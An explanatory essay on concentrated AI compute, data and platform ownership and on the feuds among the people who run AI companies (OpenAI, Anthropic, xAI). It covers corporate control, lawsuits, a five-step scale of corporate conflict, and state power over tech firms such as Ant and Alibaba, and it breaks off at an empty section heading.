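# Rivalry between the owners of large technology platforms: concentrated data and compute as a source of conflict

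## Who owns the data, the compute and the platforms

A few companies own most of the computing capacity that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on. Most of them also run services that people and other firms can hardly avoid, such as cloud computing, app stores, search engines and social networks. They compete for customers, researchers, chips and electricity. This competition could become a conflict that endangers everyone else if companies of this size, some of them controlled by one person, start trying to win by harming each other instead of by selling something better.

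Some of the people who run these companies share at least part of the worry. When OpenAI, one of these companies and the maker of ChatGPT, filed to go public in June 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a post against leaving AI in the hands of a few companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

Opinion on this rivalry divides roughly three ways. Some people expect it to turn into a struggle for power. Others expect governments and markets to keep it within the usual bounds of business. A third group worries less about the rivalry than about it ending in a single winner or a cartel, in which rivals agree to limit competition among themselves.

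### Three kinds of power, and how they feed each other

Compute is the computing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. A company with money can buy it, but only as fast as factories can make the chips.

Data here means the text, images and code that models learn from, and the records of what people click, buy and ask. Much of the text is public. The records of behaviour are held by the services people use. Another company could copy these records and the owner would still have them, so the owner's advantage over rivals depends on keeping them private.

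A platform is a service that other people and firms must use to do business, such as a cloud, an app store, a social network or the interface to an AI model. Its owner sets the price of access, decides whom to admit and sees much of the activity on it. "Owner" can mean the company that controls a platform or the person or small group that controls the company, and the two should be distinguished. A chokepoint is an input or point of access that one firm controls and its rivals cannot soon replace.

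In advertising, data, compute and platforms reinforce each other. Google and Meta use large AI models to choose which posts and advertisements each user sees. The models learn from records of users' past behaviour and need a lot of compute. Both companies attribute recent growth in their advertising business to these models, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. The platform yields data, the data and compute improve the platform, and the income pays for more chips. A company that owns almost no chips can join this cycle by buying computing capacity from others. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raised its annualised revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed for several gigawatts of additional capacity from Amazon and Google.

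The loop is not automatic, though. Amazon and Microsoft have vast compute and two of the three largest clouds, yet Epoch AI judges their in-house AI laboratories much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the front of the field using rented computers. Cloud owners can also depend on these two developers for revenue, which gives them reason to hesitate before cutting them off. Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* cites estimates by the investment bank Jefferies that the two supplied about 45% of the revenue of Google's cloud platform and 25% of that of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in the second quarter of 2026, but only about 6% at Amazon's.

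Data is also the hardest of the three to measure. Chips can be compared by their specifications, but no common unit exists for comparing a billion search queries with a billion lines of code. Claims that a few companies hold most of the useful data may well be right, but they have weaker evidence behind them than the equivalent claims about compute.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch adds up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. It takes the peak number of 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic common in AI, that a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's number, and multiplies the result by the count of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

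Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone had about five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its lead comes from chips of its own design. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers.

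Epoch AI estimated the 71% from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, and its data do not cover every chip. It assigns ownership informally, so a data centre partly owned by outside investors may count wholly as the technology company's. The conversion to H100-equivalents uses the chips' specifications on paper, and Epoch AI warns that memory, bandwidth and software can make one H100-equivalent more or less useful than another, depending on the job.

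The estimate of the five companies' share has also changed because Epoch AI corrected its data. It first put the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 it found it had in effect counted about a million H100-equivalents of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the world total by around 5%. Removing them would raise the five companies' share by three or four percentage points, which is probably most of the difference between the original and revised estimates. Both versions show the share rising over time.

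The five companies' share of AI compute is an estimate for the end of 2025, and the findings that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists for mid-September to mid-November 2026 include no newer figure. They do show that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace held through 2026, chips sold after the estimate make up more than half of all AI compute in existence by the end of the year, and a somewhat different set of companies could own them. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes the AI laboratories as "becoming hyperscalers" themselves, which could lower the five companies' share but would hardly spread ownership widely.

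*Hyperscale Data Centers to Reach 67% of Global Capacity by 2031* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's finding that hyperscale operators account for 48% of all data-centre capacity, including the server rooms that ordinary businesses run for themselves. This share is lower than Epoch's figure for AI chips. Synergy and Epoch count different groups of firms, so the two percentages are not exactly comparable, but AI chips do look more concentrated than data centres in general.

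### Who uses them

Owning chips and using them are different things. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, whether or not it owns the chips it uses, and cloud companies own virtually all the capacity on which OpenAI and Anthropic work. Sometimes the landlord is a direct competitor: Epoch AI lists the Colossus 1 data centre under SpaceXAI as owner and Anthropic as user. (SpaceXAI is the former xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of his rocket company SpaceX.)

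For anyone who wants to know which developers can train the next large model, use matters more than title. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, covering research, training and the running of models for customers:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
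| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimates in the table vary in quality. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025), and Epoch AI uses Nvidia's sales mix to convert that power into a number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives a similar figure, 1.64 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the figure for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity it thought Anthropic had. Epoch widens the interval for Anthropic because a rival's guess is not an ideal source. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, the uncertainty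 is about how each parent divides its machines among the laboratory, the advertising systems and, at Google, outside cloud customers.

The companies in the table form an oligopoly of near equals. The largest median is about 2.8 times the smallest, which is a small multiple in this industry. SpaceXAI, fifth in the table, had more compute in December 2025 than the roughly 386,000 H100-equivalents Epoch estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2024. OpenAI's whole interval lies inside Google DeepMind's, so nobody can say with confidence which of them was ahead.

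The order may have changed since. Josh You of Epoch finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, at threefold a year, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for the whole year, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Spending is only a rough guide to capacity, but the gap between the two companies has probably narrowed.

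The five developers also use less of the world's compute than their prominence suggests. Their median estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or some 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI uses as its reference figure for chips then in operation. If chips take longer to install after sale than Epoch assumes, the share is closer to half. The rest goes to smaller developers, openly published models that anyone may run, recommendation systems and other kinds of AI. In principle, a developer could turn to this capacity if one supplier refused it. Epoch expects the leading developers to take up much of it within a few years if they keep growing faster than the industry.

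Two ideas from the theory of conflict apply to rivals this evenly matched. In what economists call a contest, rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize, and the losers do not recover what they spent. A commitment problem arises when both sides would prefer a settlement, but it fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. Developers whose rank can change within a year have some reason to worry about both.

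### Who controls the companies

Part of the argument about conflict concerns the ambitions, fears and quarrels of individuals. How much weight that part deserves depends on whether anyone can stop the person in charge.

Elon Musk held about 85% of the votes at SpaceX before the company listed its shares in June 2026, through a class of stock that carries ten votes a share, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Under the terms of the listing, shareholders who together own less than 3% of the stock cannot sue, and those with a grievance must go to arbitration individually. Musk described a more modest standard for Tesla, his car company, in July 2025, when he said he wanted enough control to steer it but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

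Anthropic spreads control over more people. Under the prospectus it filed in the autumn of 2026, an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and a company belonging to the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors (The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?*). Each founder has one vote in that company (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*) and the majority decides, so any four of the seven can direct it. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly and would have to work through the directors it appoints.

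OpenAI began as a nonprofit and is now a public benefit corporation, a business whose board must weigh society's interests as well as shareholders'. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI files paperwork for IPO, capping wave of 3 mega debuts* describes it as still "technically" under the control of a nonprofit. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* reports that this nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns only about a quarter of the stock. Its control must therefore rest on special rights rather than its shares, and it is hard to know how it would use those rights against a determined chief executive.

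Among the hyperscalers, Google and Facebook (now Meta) both created shares with extra votes before they went public, which gave their founders control out of proportion to their stakes. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have no such founder shares, although Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, holds a very large block of its ordinary stock. Several of the large technology companies have also bought into the independent developers. These are not controlling stakes, as Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, concedes while complaining that they get too little attention, and at Anthropic the class of shares meant for strategic partners carries no general voting rights at all, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

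An owner whom shareholders cannot remove is free to start an unprofitable fight with a rival, or to refuse a profitable one. Courts, lenders, employees and customers still constrain both choices, but investors who care more about profit than about winning no longer do.

### A scale of conflict

"Conflict" can mean anything from a price cut to a war, and arguments about the danger go wrong when people switch between meanings without noticing. A five-step scale helps to distinguish them.

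1. Ordinary competition: better models, lower prices, bigger data centres, higher pay for a rival's researchers. Companies can die of this, and often do.
2. Exclusion from an input or platform: an owner refuses a rival chips, cloud capacity, data or a place in an app store.
3. Legal and political attack: lawsuits, complaints to regulators, lobbying and publicity campaigns that aim to disable a rival. Musk's suit against OpenAI belongs here. He sought to remove Altman and to undo the company's conversion to a for-profit business, and lost in May 2026 when a jury found that he had filed too late.
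4. Sabotage or intrusion: breaking into a rival's systems, stealing its models, corrupting its training data, damaging its data centres or their power supply.
5. Armed force: violence by guards, by hired fighters, or by a government's forces acting on a company's behalf. Private companies have gone this far before. The English East India Company was a company-state, a chartered trading company that also taxed, judged and waged war.

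The steps classify conduct by the means a rival uses, whether or not the conduct was justified. Coercive competition means winning by harming or threatening a rival rather than by offering customers something better. Steps four and five always involve harm or the threat of it, but steps two and three may not. For example, a cloud company can turn a competitor away because it needs the machines itself, and some lawsuits have merit.

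A higher-numbered step does not always do more damage to outsiders. The secret theft of a rival's model might hurt nobody else for years, while a sudden exclusion from a large cloud could take down hospitals and banks that had no part in the dispute. Rivals can also skip steps. The largest break comes between steps three and four, because through step three both sides still accept, however reluctantly, that a judge or a regulator can settle the matter.

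## The view that rivalry among owners will turn into a struggle for power

Gautam Mukunda, who writes about management for Bloomberg, thinks the companies building advanced AI are fighting for power, not just customers. His 2026 essay, published in The Star as *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, starts with a summit of the Group of Seven, a club of rich democracies, where world leaders treated executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as peers. People who share his view can make their case in four steps. The case depends on what particular people want and fear, so "owner" here means the person or small group in control.

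1. The prize is power as well as profit. The leading developers say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Whoever controlled it could gain a hold over economies, armies and governments.
2. Power is relative. Everyone can become wealthier at once, Mukunda writes, but not everyone can become more powerful. One owner's gain is another's loss.
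3. Each owner thinks the others unfit to hold this power, because they are reckless, dishonest or too fond of control.
4. So each owner will spend more, risk more and fight harder than a normal market would justify.

Fear of a rival can lead an owner to spend far more on winning than profit alone would justify. Suppose that beating a rival would bring a company $10 billion more in profit than losing to it. Shareholders who care only about money would want it to spend at most $10 billion on winning. But if the owner would also pay $5 billion to hold the power himself and $20 billion to keep it from a man he considers dangerous, he would spend up to $35 billion. Good intentions are therefore less reassuring than one might hope, because an owner who wants nothing for himself but is sure that his rival would ruin the world may fight harder than a greedy one.

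The second step is weaker, as Mukunda's own example shows. Three competing companies all got seats at the same summit, and the losers, as he tells it, were the people who represent everyone else. Owners can evidently gain power together at the expense of governments and the public, and those who notice this have a reason to cooperate.

### Whether the lack of a monopoly makes it worse

No company has a monopoly on AI, but Mukunda argues that AI companies' valuations "only make sense if one of them ends up a monopoly". If none does, he says, they will compete for power with each other as well as with the state, which could make the struggle "more intense, not less".

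The claim about valuations is too strong. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A month later, a Reuters report in Daily Sabah said OpenAI was aiming to go public at a valuation of around $1 trillion, while Anthropic was preparing its own listing. If a company is valued at 25 times its annual profit, it has to earn $40 billion a year to be worth $1 trillion. Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, each earn more than that while competing with one another in cloud computing.

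High valuations are also possible if investors expect a single winner but cannot tell which company it will be. If a company has a chance *p* of becoming a monopoly worth *M*, and would otherwise be worth *L*, investors should pay about *pM* + (1 − *p*)*L* for it today. If OpenAI has a 50% chance of winning and would be worth nothing if it lost, a price of $852 billion implies a monopoly worth about $1.7 trillion. Several technology companies that face strong competitors are already worth more than that. The prices are therefore consistent with investors expecting either one winner or several.

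A weaker version of the premise is more plausible. The leading models are fairly close substitutes, and a long price war could keep profits far below what is needed to justify the spending on data centres. Some owners would then badly need a rival to fail, but they would also have less money to fight with, because investors who had expected a monopoly would stop funding them. Mukunda's argument is stronger without the point about valuations, since its conclusion requires only several strong companies and a prize that none of their owners will concede.

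### How fear of one company led to three more

The best evidence for the third step comes from the history of OpenAI. In early 2015, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind led the field of AI. In May of that year, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

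Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too* describes a 2025 deposition in which Musk recalled asking Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen to people once AGI existed. Page called him a "speciesist". This and other conversations led Musk to fear "a unipolar world where any one person would control AI", and he was thinking of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. A ten-year-old memory given in a lawsuit deserves some suspicion, but Musk's emails from the time are consistent with it. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

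The founders were less troubled by a handful of people holding the power. Altman first proposed a group of five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates. Under his proposal, the technology would be used for "the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it was not obvious.

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit counterweight to Google. By 2017 its leaders had concluded that they would need far more compute than they had imagined. In an email that July, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, listed what the organisation had to do, including "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought that exclusive access to one start-up's chips, if the designs were real, could put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI was now itself seeking control over a resource that its rivals would need. It published the email with many others to rebut Musk's lawsuit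 (OpenAI, 2024).

OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money, but fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted more than half the shares and to be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He described a board of perhaps 16 people on which he would have a quarter of the influence, and said that if everyone else opposed him, he should probably lose. OpenAI's timeline of the talks describes his position only as a demand for "absolute control".

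Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, did not trust Musk to give up control later. On 20 September 2017 they wrote to him and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that all of them feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk answered nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

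These emails are unusually good evidence that the founders feared one another, because they wrote them in private, years before any lawsuit, to people they still hoped to work with. But the emails became public through a court case in which each side picked the passages that helped it, and some of them suggest otherwise. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was unwilling to destroy the world in a close race.

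By then, Musk thought OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". After the negotiations broke down, he had proposed merging it into Tesla. The others refused, and he left in February 2018.

Anthropic came out of another quarrel inside OpenAI. An article in *The Wall Street Journal*, republished by To Vima, describes the quarrel based on interviews with people close to both sides. In 2017 Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Dario Amodei, a senior researcher, thought this was close to treason and considered resigning. Later, as research director, he kept Brockman off the project that produced OpenAI's language models. Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and they denied it. Late in 2020 Amodei told Altman that he would stay only if he reported directly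 to the board and did not have to work with Brockman. Within weeks the Amodeis and nearly a dozen others had left to found Anthropic. They said they left over safety. The article also describes disputes over power and credit, and no outsider can say how much each reason contributed.

The rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI soon affected how quickly they released products. Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude chatbot early in 2022 and held it back, it says, for safety research. OpenAI had considered releasing a chat assistant in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told his staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as they could, according to four people who spoke to Reuters. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. If OpenAI would otherwise have kept to the March plan, the rumours brought the release forward by about four months.

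Musk founded a third company, xAI, in 2023. Each founder who left to guard against the others had added another competitor. In July 2026 Musk told the editor of *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's hold on AI, but that this had sped up the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He said he had not foreseen Anthropic's split from OpenAI. Musk dislikes Altman and has a reason to call OpenAI a mistake, but the hurried launch of ChatGPT independently supports his claim that OpenAI sped up the race.

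### The feud between OpenAI and Anthropic

The quarrel between Altman and Amodei became public in 2026. Around the Super Bowl in February, Anthropic ran advertisements that mocked advertising inside a chatbot, which OpenAI was planning. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called them "funny" but "clearly dishonest". Amodei had meanwhile told colleagues that the legal battle between Altman and Musk was like the fight between Hitler and Stalin. When Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the use of AI in war, Altman announced a deal for OpenAI to do classified work for the Pentagon. Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to staff. Goldman (2026) took the episode as a sign of how few people hold power over the future of AI.

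OpenAI and Anthropic also fight over money. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's accounting overstates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that it follows established practice by booking everything customers pay, including the share that goes to partners such as Amazon and Google. Each company wanted to go public before the other. Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI filed a week later. When OpenAI's finance chief doubted that the company could be ready in time, Altman reportedly told her to work it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could.

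Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks AI models, told Reuters that this was "all-out war". But the rivals have fought with advertisements, memos and product launches, and nearly all of it is ordinary competition between people who strongly dislike each other. The worrying part is the haste, because a company that brings a release forward to beat a rival has less time to test it.

### Musk's bid for OpenAI and his lawsuit

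Musk went further than Amodei, and in 2025 he led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors*). Early that year he had also asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, whether he was interested in "bidding on the Open AI IP", according to court filings that Mother Jones quotes. OpenAI turned the offer down. Takeover bids, even hostile ones, are a normal part of business, and OpenAI could refuse this one without much harm. But the bid does show that Musk still wanted the control he had failed to get in 2017.

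Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had taken $38 million from him for a charity and then turned itself into a business, which he called a breach of charitable trust. He also claimed that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. Brockman said at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk also accused Microsoft, an early investor in OpenAI, of aiding the breach. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) lists two of the remedies he sought, $150 billion for a charitable trust and the unwinding of OpenAI's for-profit structure. He also wanted Altman removed from the board.

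OpenAI's lawyers answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk's donations came with no conditions. The Decoder (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Fear of Google had also been a reason for creating the nonprofit.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. The law allows three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains. Counted back from the lawsuit, the cut-offs were August 2021 and August 2022, respectively. Musk said he had grasped the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but the jury did not accept this. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted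 its finding the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, and no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose.

Musk called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Reports in late July still described the appeal as planned. It will be hard to win because whether he sued in time is a question of fact, which appeals courts are reluctant to reopen, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

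Each side accuses the other of what amounts to coercive competition. In his filings, Musk described OpenAI and Microsoft as building a monopoly aimed at xAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that OpenAI has also countersued, alleging "unlawful harassment". If Musk thinks his rival stole a charity, he may have wanted to hurt OpenAI and also believed every word of his complaint.

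### The contest for staff

Researchers are the one important input that no company can own, because they can resign and take what they know with them. Companies have fought over them from the start. On the day OpenAI opened, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers" to kill OpenAI, and OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk asked OpenAI in early 2017 to help with Tesla's self-driving software, and he then hired Andrej Karpathy, one of the researchers who went to help. Later that year, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to sign an agreement not to recruit OpenAI's people if the two of them left.

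The fight has since moved from salaries to lawsuits. xAI accused OpenAI of stealing secrets about xAI's data centres by hiring its employees. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed the case for the second time and did not allow xAI to amend it again. The judge found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. xAI filed a notice of appeal on 13 July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). This appeal is separate from the one Musk promised over the charity.

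Apple made a similar complaint in July 2026, when it sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees over secrets that it said had helped OpenAI build hardware. OpenAI denied this. OpenAI has since alleged that one of its own former employees took files about an unreleased product to Apple, as Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports. The alleged conduct, if it happened, would come close to sabotage or intrusion, the fourth step on the scale of conflict. So far these are only allegations, and the one court to rule on such a charge dismissed it.

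Being able to leave and start a new company has also kept some of these disputes from getting worse. When Amodei lost faith in Altman, he could find investors and rent computers, so he had no need to seize control of OpenAI. Musk, likewise, could start xAI. If money or compute for new companies ran short, people in their position would find it harder to leave and would have more reason to fight over existing companies.

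### The reply that this is an ordinary feud

Business leaders often quarrel. Reuters compares Altman and Amodei with Musk and Jeff Bezos, who have traded insults over their space companies, and with Bill Gates and Steve Jobs, who argued over whether Microsoft had copied Apple. Apple sued Microsoft over the alleged copying in 1988 and lost, but in 1997 it accepted a $150 million investment from Microsoft. The hostility between Jobs and Gates can be explained without a theory of power, and it did not prevent a deal that suited both companies.

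The same reply fits *Musk v. OpenAI* fairly well. Musk took his grievance to court and, when he lost, announced an appeal. He is also hostile to only some of his rivals. In the July interview he called Amodei principled and proposed that leading developers get a week or two to examine each other's models before release. His company also lets Anthropic use its Colossus 1 data centre. Someone who believed the third step without exception would be unlikely to do that.

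The reply is weaker on motive. Gates and Jobs argued about who had copied whom, whereas the founders of OpenAI argued in 2017 about which of them might become a dictator, when their organisation had a few dozen employees and no significant product. An ordinary commercial dispute is hard to square with that, which makes the third step of the argument believable for at least some owners. But nearly everyone involved once worked at OpenAI or helped to found it, so these disputes are closer to one case than to several, and they are weak evidence of how the heads of Amazon or Microsoft see their rivals.

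The fourth step has less evidence to support it. Fear of one another led these people to found new companies and, in Musk's case, to sue for the removal of a rival's chief executive, which profit alone does not explain. But nothing on record shows any of them using sabotage or force. Their restraint may be due as much to circumstances as to character, since they had little opportunity in 2017 and much to lose by 2026.

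The court's authority over the rival owners has not been seriously tested. The judgment was easy to obey because it took away nothing that Musk already had. If he had won, the judge could have ordered Altman's removal and made OpenAI undo its restructuring. That would have benefited Musk, a competitor whom OpenAI's founders had once suspected of wanting to be a dictator.

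## The view that governments and markets will keep the rivalry ordinary

People who expect the owners' feuds to stay within the bounds of business make two separate arguments. The first is that companies have no armies, and their staff, money and data centres are in countries whose governments can tax the companies, jail their executives, break them up or seize what they own. The second is that an owner gains little by attacking a rival, because leads in AI are short, the leading models are close substitutes, and the companies are one another's customers.

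Either argument could hold without the other. A strong government could restrain owners eager to fight, and owners with nothing to gain by fighting would leave each other alone even if the government were weak.

### Whether companies rival states

In 2021 Ian Bremmer, president of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that a handful of technology companies had become so powerful that people should think of them as similar to states. *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, his summary of the essay, uses the aftermath of the riot at the US Capitol that January as its main example. Without any government telling them to, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that rioters had used to organise. Bremmer wrote that earlier companies such as the East India Company also had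 political power, but they used it in physical territory and through governments, whereas technology companies set the rules of a digital space they had built themselves.

Bremmer conceded that states have ways to rein the companies in, because the servers, data centres, money and people behind that digital space are all in places that states control. He was unsure whether states were able and willing to use that control.

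Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied that November in *Foreign Policy*. In the extracts in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), he points out that companies owe even their limited liability and legal personhood to governments. He adds that people in an emergency turn to the state, not to the head of Apple. His best example is Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, which suddenly could not get the chips it needed because the United States government had blocked the sales. A state can therefore harm a company based outside its territory. Clifford, in *The State vs Big Tech vs Blockchains*, quotes Walt's shortest version of the argument: "Physical space is essential; digital space is optional." It is doubtful that digital space is optional now that armies and hospitals run on rented cloud computers, but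 physical space is still essential for AI because every model runs on chips in a building.

Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, called the idea of treating the companies as states "bonkers" in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, written soon after Musk bought Twitter in 2022. Drezner pointed out that China's government had kept TikTok's owner from selling the app to an American buyer, and a TikTok insider said the government would rather see the company die. The United States had restricted chip exports to China even though the rules hurt American companies. Musk had needed Saudi money to buy Twitter, which led the US government to look into the deal, and he had publicly accepted the European Union's rules for online platforms. Drezner thought Musk was trying not to anger any government he could not ignore.

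Drezner also cited Meta's falling share price and coming layoffs, but Meta has since become one of the largest owners of AI chips. In any case, a company's bad year is weak evidence that a state could overrule it. Cases in which a government gave an order and a large company complied are better evidence, and the clearest come from China.

### China's action against Ant and Alibaba

Jack Ma co-founded both Alibaba, an e-commerce company, and Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay. In October 2020 he publicly criticised China's financial regulators while Ant was preparing to sell $35 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest offering in history. On 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned him to a joint meeting (Fortune, 2020). The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before it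 was due. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cited the meeting and changes in regulation, and said that Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing.

Officials raided Alibaba on 24 December. The following April the market regulator fined it 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 sales in China, according to Xinhua's *China's top market regulator imposes penalty on Alibaba Group over monopoly conduct* (2021). Alibaba had barred merchants on its platforms from also selling through rivals such as JD.com and Pinduoduo (Oxford Law Blogs, 2021). Using a platform to shut out competitors is the second step on the scale of conflict, and in this case the state stopped the owner from doing it.

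Alibaba gave up its right to comment, defend itself or ask for a hearing, and the regulator fined it four days after presenting its objections, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that within three days of the fine, regulators had told Ant to correct its own conduct and had given 34 large internet companies a month to do the same.

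Ma then lost control of Ant. A change announced in January 2023 cut his share of the votes from more than 50% to 6.2% (Reuters, *Ant Group says Jack Ma relinquishes control of company*, 2023). No other shareholder took control in his place, according to a stock-exchange filing (Alibaba Group, *Ant Group Announced Changes to Major Shareholders' Voting Structure*, 2023). That July, regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million). Chen and Liu took the fine as the end of the crackdown (*Ant Group gets 'very manageable' $984 million fine*, 2023). The securities regulator said it was moving to "normalised supervision", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023).

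This is encouraging for anyone worried about owners whom shareholders cannot remove. China kept Ant's payment service and Ma gave up control of the company, so a state may be able to do without the person who controls a company even when it needs the company itself.

Two things limit the comparison. First, Chinese regulators faced no independent court that might have overruled or delayed them. In the US, by contrast, the Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, just before Ant's listing collapsed. The trial court ruled against Google in August 2024, and in September 2025 the judge refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Second, AI developers can change rank within a year, so a remedy that takes five years may come too late.

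The other limit is that even China has had more trouble stopping a race between companies than stopping a single offender. In the summer of 2025 Alibaba and Meituan began spending heavily on discounts to win food delivery customers, with JD.com as a third competitor. The market regulator warned them several times to no effect, according to Trivium China's *Beijing pressures platforms to end the food delivery price war* (2026). In January 2026 officials opened an investigation and complained of excessive subsidies (China Daily, 2026). In late March a state newspaper was still calling for an end to the price war.

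Alibaba could stop restricting merchants on its own, but in a price war, the first company to stop loses customers to the others. According to estimates cited by ProMarket, Meituan had 48% of the market at the end of 2025, Alibaba's service had 33% and JD.com had 19%, so no company's position was safe. Developers racing to release AI models are in a similar situation. However, the price war was legal for most of this time, and Beijing may simply have threatened less than it did in 2020.

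### Governments as scenery

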